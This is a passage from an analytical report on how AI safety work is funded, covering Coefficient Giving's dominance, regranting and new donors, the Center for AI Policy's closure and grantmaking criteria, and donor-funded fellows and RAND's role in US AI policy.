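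Coefficient Giving also estimated that the grants it suggests to outside donors are two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety grants. The estimate is part of an appeal for money, and outsiders can't check it. But if it is even roughly right, Good Ventures is leaving valuable work unfunded. Part of the reason is that Good Ventures declines some projects that Coefficient Giving's staff think are outstanding.

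In the clearest example, Coefficient Giving acknowledges that some conservative groups that might do influential work on AI policy "may not be a good fit for Good Ventures". Critics had gone further, claiming that Good Ventures avoided policy work even slightly right of centre. In late 2024, Luke Muehlhauser, who worked on AI governance and policy at Open Philanthropy, confirmed that Good Ventures did not consider itself the right funder for some kinds of right-of-centre AI advocacy, but said that the limits were fuzzy and much narrower than the critics believed. Good Ventures already supported many people who worked with Republicans.

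Muehlhauser added that his team regularly recommended right-of-centre projects to other donors, and that millions of dollars, perhaps tens of millions, were available for them. He thought good projects were scarce, as the team had found only a few that met its standard after years of searching. One critic replied that people who expect the main funder to refuse them have little reason to start such projects, and that Open Philanthropy didn't know most of the people who could do the work. Either explanation could account for the lack of good proposals. Telling them apart would require knowing how many conservatives considered starting a group but gave up because of funding.

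The critic also estimated that Good Ventures supplied at least 95% of the giving that Open Philanthropy influenced. Muehlhauser said this was untrue, especially for his own team, and later figures support him. The critic put Good Ventures' giving on Open Philanthropy's advice at about $600 million a year, and Coefficient Giving has since reported over $100 million from other donors in 2024. That would make Good Ventures' share about 86% at most, which still gave one couple's preferences great weight. The critic would have excluded money that the other donors would have given anyway, and nobody knows how much that was.

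Critics also suspected that Open Philanthropy discouraged attacks on AI companies. Muehlhauser responded by listing staff and grantees who had publicly criticised the leading companies. After a reader questioned one of the names, he acknowledged that two people on the list wrote for a publication Open Philanthropy had never funded. The remaining names are evidence that grantees can criticise the companies without automatically losing support, but we can't tell from them how many others kept quiet. Campos and Schiff worried that funders might avoid work hostile to AI companies, but there is still no documented case of this. The critic thought that attacking Good Ventures or Dustin Moskovitz personally was riskier, but gave no example of anyone who had lost a grant for doing so.

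Others thought Open Philanthropy had blacklisted groups close to the rationalists, such as Lightcone. This exclusion has weakened. In 2026 Moskovitz was among the first funders of Lightcone Commons, a grantmaking platform that Lightcone runs, and Eliezer Yudkowsky helps evaluate its applications.

The charge that money stays inside the network is harder to sustain for technical research. Open Philanthropy paid for Cybench, a test of AI models' hacking abilities that Percy Liang developed at Stanford, and it also funded research at the University of Texas at Austin on AI safety and computational complexity. Its *A Call for AI Safety Research* invited proposals for work on AI systems that might pursue goals nobody gave them. One participant in debates about its grants said that much of its technical funding went to people outside the existential-risk community, often through such open calls.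 That seems plausible, but he offered no breakdown by recipient. Another participant looked through the grants and saw mostly a few specialist non-profits, along with scattered academics he hadn't heard of.

An open call also does not determine what kind of research gets funded. Braun (2026), in *Dan Braun's Shortform*, complained that jobs and funding in AI safety reward researchers for choosing less ambitious problems. Buck Shlegeris, who heads Redwood Research, partly disagreed. He was glad that some people had pursued ambitious theory, but thought that mechanistic interpretability had drawn too many people away from other work and that its air of ambition had made the research worse. Redwood itself has received substantial support, including a grant of about $36.6 million from Coefficient Giving. If Shlegeris is right, some funding decisions that look narrow-minded may reflect reasonable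 judgements about which projects will work.

### Safety research outside the network

Many researchers make AI systems safer without belonging to this community or taking its money. *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) reviewed their work to test the common assumption that AI safety is mainly about existential risk.

The researchers completed a search of two indexes of academic publications, Web of Science and Scopus, on 1 November 2023. They looked for papers that combined a term for AI or machine learning, a word beginning "safe", "robust" or "align", and a word connected to a stage in a system's life, from design to deletion. After removing duplicates, they had 2,666 papers. They found another 117 by following citations from 11 influential papers. They then discarded papers that were not mainly about AI, did not present safety as a motive, or applied only to one narrow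 use. They labelled the remaining 383 by the risk each addressed and the method it used.

The papers addressed eight types of risk. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, which are faulty or unusual data that cause a system to make mistakes. Others dealt with attacks that trick a model, systems that nobody can properly monitor, and robots or software agents that do something dangerous while learning by trial and error. The smallest group, on undesirable behaviour, included the few papers directly about existential risk. Most of the researchers built and tested practical methods. About a tenth of the papers offered algorithms with mathematical proofs, often without experiments. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh compare this work to safety engineering in aviation and nuclear power.

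The review is good evidence that people far from effective altruism do a great deal of safety research. It is weaker evidence about one funder's influence, because Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh did not examine who paid for the papers. Much of the network's research appears in posts on LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum and in papers that have not been peer reviewed, and the review left out the posts and most of those papers. The search also ended before most of the recent growth in funding. Because the word "robust" is common in statistics, the choice of search terms probably helped make noise and outliers the largest group. A narrower definition of AI safety would have produced a smaller literature, with a larger share from the network.

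The review's own funding is a small example of money from other funders. Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, supported Kasirzadeh. A British research council and the University of Edinburgh supported Gyevnar. Schmidt Sciences is also on the 13-funder list, with $10 million for AI safety in 2025.

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh warn that equating safety with existential risk could exclude researchers who care about other dangers, mislead the public about the field, and make people who doubt the extreme predictions resist safety measures in general. Their review did not test whether any of this happens. If it does, organisers could gain allies among engineers who already work on safety by not requiring them to believe in existential risk, without waiting for the donors to change.

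### Attempts to bring in other money

Coefficient Giving says it wants more donors because policy groups need backers who suit their audience. For example, a conservative group benefits from recognisably conservative funders, and a group working on European policy benefits from European ones. Many leading grantees also want less than half of their money to come from any single source. A group that keeps Good Ventures' share just under half can accept roughly one more dollar from Good Ventures for every dollar it raises elsewhere. Coefficient Giving has also occasionally offered formal one-for-one matches.

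BlueDot Impact, which runs AI safety courses, seems to be within that limit. Its chief executive said in September 2026 that it had raised $71 million, and a three-year grant from Coefficient Giving accounts for $25.6 million, or 36%. A later grant of undisclosed size would add to that. But such a limit can hurt a group that no other donor will support, because sticking to it means refusing most of what Coefficient Giving would have given, and the group may end up smaller than before.

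Coefficient Giving also advises more than 20 other donors to AI safety, and in October 2026 it named a director to expand its advice to major philanthropists. This brings in more money but not necessarily more independent judgement, since donors who rely on the same staff are likely to hear about the same projects. AISTOF and Longview advise donors independently, so they come closer to correcting the blind spots that Coefficient Giving worries about.

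Regranting is a more radical way of spreading decisions, in which an organisation gives individuals a budget and lets them choose projects themselves. Manifund has done this for AI safety every year since 2023, and argues that specialists will notice small opportunities that a large foundation would miss. According to Manifund's *Where regrantors give*, 22 regrantors have made 331 grants worth $5.1 million. In 2025 they gave about $2 million, roughly 0.5% of what Coefficient Giving gave to AI safety.

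A small grant can still matter if it comes early. In August 2023 four regrantors gave $143,000 to help start the research group Timaeus, which later merged with Resolution. Manifund calculates that the grant, had it been an investment, would have grown 53-fold to $7.6 million, more than the whole programme had cost. But that calculation measures success by the $160 million that Coefficient Giving supplied later, so the usual funder still decided how large the group would become.

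Eleos AI, which studies whether AI systems could have welfare of their own, is better evidence of an independent route. In October 2023 a regrantor paid $7,200 for five weeks of research by Rob Long. Long founded Eleos a year later, and it has raised over $2 million from funders including Longview and the Swiss non-profit Macroscopic.

Sceptics of regranting suspected that the new decision-makers would be the people who already received grants. Manifund says it mostly avoids inviting existing grantmakers, though it made an exception for one from Longview. It also says many of its best regrantors have been employees of AI companies. They may well know more about the research than a foundation's staff, but they have reasons to be careful about work that would hurt their employers.

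Donors have also begun to share grant rounds. Tallinn was the only funder of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's rounds until Moskovitz joined in 2026. Moskovitz is providing $29.0 million of the $63.1 million that the fund's advisers recommended in its main round. On Lightcone Commons, several donors can split the cost of a project they all like and follow the evaluators they trust. Its first round was expected to distribute about $45 million, and Tallinn and Moskovitz were again among the funders. These rounds give more people a say in where the money goes, but much of it still comes from Tallinn and Moskovitz. Many of the evaluators on Lightcone Commons, including Yudkowsky and Ngo, are well known in the same community.

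New funders have done more to change the totals. On the 13-funder list, Coefficient Giving's contribution rises from $409 million in 2025 to $1 billion in 2026, while the other funders' combined contribution rises from $157 million to about $850 million. Coefficient Giving's share therefore falls from 72% to 54%.

Some of this progress is uncertain. The figure of about $250 million for the OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, is an estimate. Without that estimate, Coefficient Giving's share would be 62%. By 1 November the foundation had not published a list of the AI grants it had described in June. Longview has taken down the page where it said it aimed to move $200 million. The Long-Term Future Fund, an older alternative that once gave $5 million to $6 million a year, mostly in small grants, closed in August 2026, and its successor has not yet published any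 grants.

Donations from Anthropic's newly wealthy staff could change the totals again, but Pollard (2026) reports in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* that many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. Many also have close ties to effective altruism, according to AFP's *From Carnegie to Claude* (2026).

The Astralis Foundation, based in Britain with a sister foundation in Sweden, looks more like a separate source of money. It pools donations from well over a dozen donors in several countries, none of whom dominates, and takes no money from major AI companies or their employees. Astralis planned to give around $100 million in 2026, a tenth of Coefficient Giving's allocation for catastrophic risks. In Astralis's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, the foundation and Macroscopic offered about $10 million for work on how countries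 other than the United States and China can help make AI safe. European groups that want a European funder now have at least one large option, although Astralis finds its grantees itself and doesn't normally accept unsolicited applications.

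## The Center for AI Policy and how grants are decided

The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) was a Washington advocacy group that tried to persuade Congress to pass binding safety rules for advanced AI. It launched in June 2023, and by June 2025 it had run out of money and stopped work. Several of the largest AI safety funders had turned it down. Its executive director, Jason Green-Lowe, blamed how those funders choose grants in his seven-part series *An Activist View of AI Governance* (2025).

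Green-Lowe was an interested party, since the first part of the series asked for donations to CAIP and the rest argued for spending more on the kind of work he did. But he had also been an effective altruist for 15 years, so he knew the network from the inside, and he published the emails in which two funders turned him down.

### What CAIP did and how it ran out of money

CAIP started as a small team led by Thomas Larsen and funded by private donors and a programme called Lightspeed Grants. In its launch post, *Introducing the Center for AI Policy*, the team said it was openly telling policymakers that it made its proposals because of the risk of human extinction.

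In April 2024 CAIP published a model bill. It would have required private auditors to examine the most advanced AI models and created a small government office that could block a model's release if the audit looked inadequate. It also included liability for catastrophes, security rules for the largest data centres and emergency powers. A year later CAIP rewrote the bill to rely more on private auditors, hoping to attract Republicans.

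By Green-Lowe's count, CAIP held 20 events and 406 meetings with congressional offices, and appeared in 46 pieces of independent journalism. Fortune (2025), for example, quoted him on reported cuts to the US AI Safety Institute. Three offices, which he would not name, accepted CAIP's edits to their draft bills. None of the bills passed, though he pointed out that Congress passed very little else that session. A former CAIP employee later wrote that nobody really knew whether the work had made a difference.

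CAIP needed at least $1.6 million a year to keep its team of ten. In May 2025 it had about $150,000 left, enough for one more month. Green-Lowe said CAIP's funding had fallen by more than half since 2024, when several donors wrote six-figure cheques after a half-hour video call. He listed eight organisations and people who had declined to help: Open Philanthropy, Longview, Macroscopic, the Long-Term Future Fund, Manifund, MIRI, the blogger Scott Alexander and JueYan Zhang.

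CAIP lost favour less suddenly than this suggests. The Long-Term Future Fund had already rejected it with a form letter in March 2024, when, by Green-Lowe's account, CAIP's reputation was still good. The six-figure cheques also complicate his argument, because they show that CAIP had grown thanks to the informal methods he later objected to.

The eight refusals may not have been independent judgements. Some funders told CAIP they had heard from third parties that it was a poor use of money. An adviser to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which had supported CAIP before, admitted to "mainly deferring to what DC people told me". Smaller donors had reason to defer to the large ones. One commenter on the appeal for donations advised caution because funders usually know more than outsiders and rarely publish their criticisms. That is sensible for any one donor, but if everybody does it, a few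 private opinions can decide whether a group survives.

### Three researchers for every advocate

Green-Lowe's wider argument starts with a count of people working on AI governance (the laws, standards and institutions that control AI) in the United States. He used organisations' websites and LinkedIn profiles to count the equivalent of 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 full-time advocates, or 3.6 researchers per advocate. He classed fellows and policy analysts as researchers, and government relations and communications staff as advocates. He divided managers and support staff between the two groups according to what their organisation did.

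Some of Green-Lowe's choices made little difference to the ratio of researchers to advocates. He left out CAIP's own ten staff because he expected them to lose their jobs, and counting them all as advocates would lower the ratio to 3.1. He also left out 22 people at Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, and adding them to the researchers would raise it to 4.0. Some researchers also lobby. Green-Lowe assumed that they spend a tenth of their time on it and are half as effective as professionals, and he still got a ratio of almost three to one.

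Relying on job titles is a bigger weakness, since a policy analyst in Washington may spend much of the week briefing congressional staff. Green-Lowe also made snap judgements about who worked on AI governance. He shares his list only on request, because some of the organisations prefer a low profile, so outsiders can't easily check it.

Even an accurate ratio would not show that the field has too many researchers. Green-Lowe argues that advocates influence the government directly, while researchers mostly help the advocates. He compares this to a building site, where one surveyor can make a thousand carpenters more productive but a crew of two can't spare anyone to survey. He also lists eleven policy ideas that researchers had proposed but nobody had turned into detailed legislation. That list is better evidence than the ratio, because it suggests another advocate would have had work to do.

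A failed research grant usually wastes only money, but clumsy lobbying can make an issue partisan or help pass a bad law that Congress is unlikely to repeal. The former CAIP employee accepted that this justified a higher standard for advocacy grants, but thought funders had set it too high. The employee estimated, very roughly, that 2.5% of AI safety money went to direct advocacy, with a plausible range of 1% to 15%. That share of the $566 million on Manifund's list for 2025 would be about $14 million.

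### The people who choose the grants

To explain the imbalance, Green-Lowe examined the public profiles of people who worked on AI grants at Open Philanthropy, Longview, Macroscopic, the Long-Term Future Fund and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Only one definitely had several years' experience in political advocacy. He counted five borderline cases as half an expert each, and ten people with roughly a year of internships or side projects as 15% of an expert each. His total was 5 political experts (1 + 2.5 + 1.5), compared with the equivalent of 19 people with a background in research, or 3.8 researchers per political expert.

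The group is so small that the ratio would be 2.2 if all five borderline cases were advocates and 8.6 if all five were researchers. The five seem to have included jobs that Longview had not yet filled. Green-Lowe also counted a few recent graduates as researchers and gave no credit for policy research at Washington think tanks. He left out the Survival and Flourishing Fund's anonymous advisers and the outside experts whom funders consult, many of whom he thought were too junior.

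He then looked for grantmaking experience outside effective altruism and found essentially none among the people who handled AI grants. One had spent a decade as a chief development officer, which is mostly a fundraising job, and five had held other posts at ordinary charities. This result depends on leaving out colleagues who worked on other causes. For example, Carl Robichaud of Longview had spent ten years running nuclear security grants at the Carnegie Corporation, and Longview's AI team could have asked him for advice.

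Green-Lowe thinks these backgrounds bias the grants. People who have done research find research proposals easier to appreciate, and they may be friends with the applicants. Because the grantmakers don't score applications against detailed written standards, they can miss this preference. They also can't rely on results to correct it. A charity that gives out mosquito nets can see whether malaria falls, but a funder of AI governance may not find out whether its grants prevented a catastrophe until it is too late to change them. Open Philanthropy warned in 2016 that its approach risked leaving decisions to "an intellectually insulated set of people who reinforce each others' views".

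Green-Lowe admits he can't read grantmakers' minds. He infers the bias because he thinks he has ruled out every good reason for preferring research. But a funder that had good reasons to value research would also hire people who understood it, so the preference may have come before the hiring. He also claims that funders made about three research grants for every advocacy grant, but this appears to rest on his count of employees, who may have had other sources of money. A more direct test would be to give the same applications to reviewers with and without political experience and compare their choices.

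Open Philanthropy recommended a significant grant to Americans for Responsible Innovation, another Washington group that lobbies on AI, so it was not opposed to all advocacy. The Survival and Flourishing Fund supported several such groups.

### Scoring a lobbying group

Before joining CAIP, Green-Lowe worked for five years at HomeBase, which ran yearly grant competitions for homelessness services in about 30 counties in the western United States. HomeBase followed a procedure required by federal law. It announced the budget, goals and scoring rules in advance. A rapid rehousing project could earn up to 8 points for providing as many apartments as it had promised, up to 3 for enrolling its clients in health insurance and up to 2 for helping them increase their incomes. For criteria that couldn't be measured numerically, HomeBase described what would earn each point and averaged the scores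 of independent judges. It then ranked the applicants and published the results, so that losing applicants could see where they had fallen short.

AI safety funders had criteria too, but much looser ones. Open Philanthropy listed six considerations for AI governance grants, including track record and cost-effectiveness, and said it weighed them "holistically". Managers at the Long-Term Future Fund scored each application from −5 to +5, without specifying what earned a point, and approved it if the average passed a threshold, at one time 2.9.

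Green-Lowe suggested things a funder could measure in an advocacy group, such as meetings, press coverage and changes to bills. The scoring system below is an invented example that applies his approach to CAIP.

| Criterion | How a group earns points | Maximum | CAIP's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | 1 point for every 25 meetings a year with senior congressional staff | 4 | 0 to 4 (406 meetings in all, number with senior staff unknown) |
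| Changes to bills | 2 points for each office that accepts a safety edit | 6 | 6 (three offices) |
| Changes to the law | 3 points for each provision that Congress passes | 6 | 0 |
| Endorsements | 1 point for each sponsor that quotes the group's support | 2 | 2 (three sponsors) |
| Press | 1 point for every 20 appearances in independent media | 2 | 2 (46 appearances) |
| Total | | 20 | 10 to 14 |

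CAIP would get between 50% and 70% of the points. If the funder doubled the points for changing the law, CAIP's share would fall to between 38% and 54%. The funder would still have to use its judgement to set the weights, but it would have to set them before it knew who would benefit. Green-Lowe said if he had known what donors expected in 2023, he might have told them he couldn't do it on their budget.

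A table like this would still not settle his main complaint. HomeBase compared homelessness services with each other, and a funder could use the table to compare CAIP with other lobbyists, but not with a research institute. That would require a common unit, and a manager at the Long-Term Future Fund once suggested the "micro-doom", a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe. Green-Lowe estimated that CAIP cost the movement $2 million. If CAIP had lowered the chance of catastrophe by 0.01 percentage points, it would have prevented 100 micro-dooms at $20,000 each. If it had lowered the chance by a tenth as much, each would have cost $200,000. Nobody can tell which estimate is closer, and the manager later told Green-Lowe that grantmakers mostly have to rely on qualitative judgement.

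### The case for judgement

Green-Lowe sent drafts of his last two posts to the five funders a week before he published them. Several people corrected factual errors, but he thought none of them had answered his central criticism. One warned that public complaints would make it harder to recruit the political experts he wanted funders to hire. A manager at the Long-Term Future Fund doubted that any functional fund had formal criteria, but Green-Lowe had examples from several foundations that did.

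Another grantmaker worried that groups would chase whatever a funder measured, for instance by booking hundreds of meetings with staff who had no influence. Green-Lowe replied that funders could also score the quality of meetings, and should feel free to overrule a score if they wrote down why. This makes his proposal more modest than it first appears, since funders could keep their discretion and would only have to explain how they used it.

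Relying on judgement rather than scores is easier to defend when a few grants do most of the good. Stein-Perlman (2026), in *Some things I noticed while LARPing as a grantmaker*, argues that most of the value comes from finding or creating exceptional projects, and much less from ranking those near the cut-off. In 2019 Open Philanthropy gave $250,000 to a summer programme that some students ran as a side project, which became MATS and now trains around 100 people at a time for careers in AI safety. The original programme would probably have scored too low for funding under a system that rewarded past results. HomeBase could also learn from similar services every year, whereas major AI laws are so rare that nearly every lobbying group would score zero for passing one.

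But rare outcomes also make judgement harder to learn. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a hiring appeal from May 2026, Coefficient Giving says it has spent over a decade watching what its AI grants achieved and has private information about grantees. If so, it gets more feedback than Green-Lowe believed, though outsiders can't see what it learned. Publishing those lessons would help applicants even without a points system. *Some ways I think about evaluating grant applications* offers rules of thumb that applicants can plan around or dispute, such as a liking for projects that compile useful public information.

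Good groups sometimes wait for money only because nobody has time to assess them. When Scott Alexander asked why five organisations he rated highly still needed funds, a Coefficient Giving grantmaker replied that some groups were in a queue and others fell below its standard for additional spending. Green-Lowe had calculated that Open Philanthropy could pay a couple of people to write and explain scoring rules for about half a percent of its AI governance grants. Coefficient Giving has the money to hire them, but it says that suitable staff are hard to find.

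### Other reasons for refusing CAIP

In its refusal, Open Philanthropy praised CAIP's policy ideas but doubted its "political aptitudes" and found its lobbying record too weak. It also said that money for lobbying groups was scarce, partly because their donors get less favourable tax treatment. Green-Lowe complained, reasonably, that Open Philanthropy had not said what a strong record would look like. But it had criticised CAIP's work, and in his May appeal he had said that none of the eight had shared any specific criticisms. The criticisms also suggest that Open Philanthropy wanted better lobbyists, not that it preferred researchers.

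The former employee thought that CAIP had hired too quickly, put people in unsuitable jobs and lacked a clear direction. Several people who knew the funders told the employee that problems like these had mattered more than any opposition to advocacy. Larsen had also left in spring 2024, and commenters suggested that donors had trusted him personally and lost confidence when he left. Green-Lowe agreed that this was the most important part of the story. This explanation supports Green-Lowe's complaint about informal decisions but weakens his theory about researchers, because donors had been willing to fund advocacy when they trusted the person in charge.

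A commenter who works in government relations said that press coverage, including in Politico, had tied AI safety lobbyists to their funders and made federal policy work riskier for prominent donors. The commenter did not know whether this had affected CAIP. If it had, the perception that a small network controls AI safety would have led donors inside that network to withhold money from an advocacy group, before any outside ally had to decide whether to join it.

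Another commenter wondered whether donors' financial ties to AI companies had counted against CAIP, but noted that Jaan Tallinn had helped fund it despite his early investment in Anthropic.

### Money for advocacy since 2025

A commenter on a 2026 Transformer article about campaign donations said that donors in these circles have become more interested in politics since CAIP closed. Coefficient Giving has also changed how it finds projects. It closed an open call for proposals so that its staff could spend more time identifying gaps, recruiting founders and helping them start new organisations. Some of the projects it wants would include advocacy, such as pushing for better ways to monitor AI models' reasoning. This approach could produce the advocacy groups that Green-Lowe wanted, but it gives grantmakers even more discretion and makes it harder for groups they haven't sought out to apply.

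There is no sign yet that the balance between research and advocacy has shifted. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* (2026) still gives about 3.6 researchers per advocate, the same as Green-Lowe's count from 2025. Funding for advocacy may have grown anyway. The total funding on Manifund's list is expected to more than triple from 2025 to 2026, so if advocacy still received 2.5% of it, advocacy would get about $46 million in 2026.

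## Funded fellows and the government safety institutes

The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit, trains specialists, mostly in AI and biotechnology, and pays them to work for a year or two in Congress, a federal agency or a think tank. Some work inside congressional offices, which CAIP had to ask for meetings. Open Philanthropy set aside nearly $3 million in 2022 for the first group of fellows.

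In October 2023, Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* described the fellowships as part of a network that was steering Washington's attention toward AI's most extreme dangers. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, relied on three senators to lead his work on AI legislation, and each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. So did Richard Blumenthal, who wanted the government to license companies that develop advanced AI. Current and former fellows also worked at the Defense, Homeland Security and State departments and on two congressional committees that handle AI.

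### Who pays, chooses and supervises a Horizon fellow

Horizon selects the fellows and gives them about ten weeks of part-time training. It then introduces them to possible hosts, and a placement goes ahead if both sides want it. Horizon pays the salary, which for most fellows was $105,000 in 2023, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023). The host supervises the fellow and directs the work, according to the programme's entry in Grantable, a funding database.

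Under these rules, neither Horizon nor its donors can order a fellow to write a bill, but they could still influence policy by choosing people likely to give one kind of advice. Horizon and Open Philanthropy both deny screening applicants for their beliefs about AI risk. But Politico found a document from August 2022 in which Open Philanthropy said it was open to applicants who shared its interest in global catastrophes and the long-term effects of technology. In the same document, it promised ideological diversity and said that candidates did not need any particular worldview. Horizon's later web page left out this language.

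Open Philanthropy's list of the first 15 fellows shows that ten went to think tanks, three to federal agencies and only two to Congress. At least three had worked at research centres that study existential or other extreme risks, including the Future of Humanity Institute. But Michael Yang had worked on algorithmic fairness, and Krystal Jackson had been an organiser for Data for Black Lives. That group later helped hold a congressional briefing on the harm AI already does to civil rights, as part of an effort to counter Open Philanthropy's influence. The biographies don't show who applied and was turned down, but they suggest that the fellows weren't chosen only for their fear of AI.

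Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's director, told Politico that the programme was "not for the pursuit of particular policy goals". Horizon also refuses money from donors who want to use the fellowship to influence specific policies. Zwetsloot said Open Philanthropy had been hands-off from the start, although he ran the fellowship's first round as an Open Philanthropy consultant, before Horizon was a separate organisation.

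Horizon's finances are harder to assess. Good Ventures gave it $11.8 million in 2023, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. Horizon spent $2.66 million in its first year as an independent organisation, so a gift of that size could have covered several years of spending. But Cause IQ, which compiles charities' tax filings, lists $3.9 million in contributions to Horizon for 2023. The two figures may differ because charities can record a multi-year grant in the year a donor promises it.

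In 2024 the National Philanthropic Trust and Vanguard Charitable gave Horizon about $10.9 million between them, according to Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*. Both hold money for other donors and give it out on their advice, so the filings don't identify the original donors. The Lonsdale family's fund is also a known supporter. Cause IQ lists Michael Kratsios, who became President Trump's science adviser in 2025, as a Horizon board member. By the Examiner's count, Horizon had placed nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones.

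Critics object to the arrangement even if no fellow does a donor a favour. Tim Stretton, who monitors Congress for the Project On Government Oversight, thinks fellows should not work on issues in which their funder has a policy interest. David Skaggs, a former Democratic congressman and longtime chair of the Office of Congressional Ethics, said routing the money through Horizon made its source less visible. He asked people to imagine a pro-Israel lobby paying for foreign policy experts in congressional offices through a separate foundation.

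Nobody has published evidence that a fellow changed a bill, such as a draft, an email or a colleague's account of a provision that the senator would otherwise have left out. Blumenthal's office would not say whether its fellow, who came directly from OpenAI, worked on the licensing plan, but said that the senator made his own decisions. Martin Heinrich's office said that senior aides always supervised its fellow, and Todd Young's said that its fellow worked mainly on biotechnology. The offices would probably have given these answers whether or not the fellows had influence.

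Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had also urged Congress to adopt licensing. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that it would protect OpenAI and Anthropic from smaller competitors. But Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, opposed licensing because it "looks like picking winners". The licensing plan never became law.

A later case has the same gap. In August 2025 Senator Jim Banks, a Republican who had hosted a Horizon fellow, introduced a bill to give American customers priority over foreign ones in buying advanced chips. His office didn't answer when the Washington Examiner asked whether the fellow had helped to shape the bill. Many effective altruists favour restricting chip exports to China, but so do many national security conservatives, so Banks could have introduced the bill without a fellow suggesting it.

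### Fellows paid partly by technology companies

Like Horizon, the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) paid for AI staff in Congress. It has sent scientists to Washington for 50 years, and in late 2023 it added six AI fellows. *Key Congress Staffers in AI Debate Are Funded by Tech Giants* (Bordelon, 2023) reported that about 35% of the money came from Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia. Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive who advised Microsoft's chief executive and OpenAI, had proposed the programme and asked friends at the companies to donate. Horizon contributed $150,000. Two of the six fellows went to the offices of Heinrich and Mike Rounds, which already had Horizon fellows.

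The programmes protect themselves from their donors in different ways:

| Programme | Where the money comes from | Limit on donors |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon | Good Ventures, other foundations, donor-advised funds | No money given to influence a specific policy |
| AAAS fellows for AI | Five technology companies (about 35%), foundations, non-profits, individuals | Companies have no say in choosing fellows or offices |
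| TechCongress | Foundations | No corporate money, and no donor above 20% of the budget |
| Congressional Black Caucus Foundation | Google and Facebook each sponsor one technology fellow | Companies say they don't choose fellows or offices |

TechCongress has the strictest rules. LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman funded its launch, but it later replaced technology money with grants from foundations such as Ford and Knight. It is also wary of applicants who want to work only on AI. Capping each donor at 20% of funding means the programme can survive losing any one of them, though it does not guarantee independence, since five donors could share the same opinions.

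The caucus foundation's fellows publicly carry their sponsors' names, so no one can object that the donors are hidden. Zach Graves of the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-of-centre technology policy group, still called the arrangement almost certainly unethical. Disclosure therefore resolves Skaggs's objection but not Stretton's.

The AAAS fellowships also make it harder to treat Open Philanthropy's programme as unusual. An AI company has a direct financial interest in AI rules, whereas Open Philanthropy said that neither it nor its funders were acting for financial gain. Dustin Moskovitz promised to put any returns from his Anthropic shares into philanthropy. *Playing Both Sides* (Winters, 2022) describes a similar arrangement in the White House, where the foundation of Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, had indirectly paid staff of the science office.

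### RAND and the executive order

The RAND Corporation, a research organisation that has advised the US government for decades, offers better evidence of influence on an actual text. Open Philanthropy gave it $5.5 million in April 2023 to study risks from advanced AI and $10 million in May for biosecurity. RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, could decide how to spend both grants. He had founded Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which received $97 million from Open Philanthropy between 2019 and 2021, and had then worked on technology policy in President Biden's White House. In September 2023 he joined the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can choose some of Anthropic's directors. RAND described him as "financially disinterested", and he left the trust that December.

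On 30 October 2023 Biden signed an executive order on AI. Its fourth section required companies developing the most powerful models to tell the government about the models' training and share the results of safety tests. Days earlier, Matheny had told RAND staff that their analyses had "informed" a coming White House action, according to the Washington Examiner. Politico then reported that RAND had played a key part in drafting the order, and DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden's Executive Order* (2023) summarised Politico's findings.

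Senator Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), made the case against RAND in a letter to Matheny. He cited Politico's report that RAND staff had supplied "substantial" written drafts, especially for the fourth section. He noted that the order included all six recommendations that Jeff Alstott, a senior RAND scientist, had made to a Senate panel six weeks before Biden signed it. RAND's spokesperson had described a smaller contribution, initial recommendations for some provisions. RAND has said that Matheny had no role in crafting the order.

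According to an AI researcher in Politico's report, quoted by the conservative site Liberty Nation, a helper gives technical assistance when the White House knows what it wants and asks for help with the wording, but runs an "influence operation" when it is the first to recommend the provision. RAND's own description, "initial recommendations", is closer to the second. The overlap with Alstott's testimony is weaker evidence of influence, because he may have recommended things that officials were already planning.

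RAND therefore probably changed the text of the order, but this doesn't show that Open Philanthropy did, because RAND might have offered the same advice without the grants. In April 2023, the month of the first grant, Alstott was already circulating a detailed plan for licensing AI companies, which he said he had shared with about 40 congressional staff. He asked recipients to keep it off the public internet, and RAND later explained that it wasn't final. Both he and Matheny had worked in the White House before the grants. Open Philanthropy more likely funded people whose views it already liked than changed their views through its grants.

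The grants may also have mattered by paying for more people to do the work. An organisation with $15.5 million for AI and biosecurity can produce draft provisions at short notice, which an equally knowledgeable critic with no staff can't do. Evidence about what RAND's AI team would have looked like without the money would help to test this. RAND says its rules prevent funders from influencing its conclusions, which may be true but doesn't address whether the grants made the team larger.

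The network did not get everything it wanted. The order required companies to submit reports but not to obtain licences, and Trump revoked it on his first day back in office in January 2025. Some of RAND's staff also objected to the ties. *The billionaire bucks shaping AI policy* (2023), a Politico newsletter, described a wave of concern inside the organisation.

Biden's White House had also hired from the network directly. Matheny brought in Ben Buchanan from CSET, who became one of the main architects of the limits on selling advanced chips to China. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) cites records showing that Georgetown kept paying his salary and the government reimbursed it every month, so taxpayers, not Open Philanthropy, ultimately paid for his work in the White House. Buchanan said he had answered only to Biden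 and senior White House staff. Anthropic later asked the Trump administration to keep the chip limits, but this shared preference doesn't establish who persuaded whom.

### The dispute over safety grants at NIST

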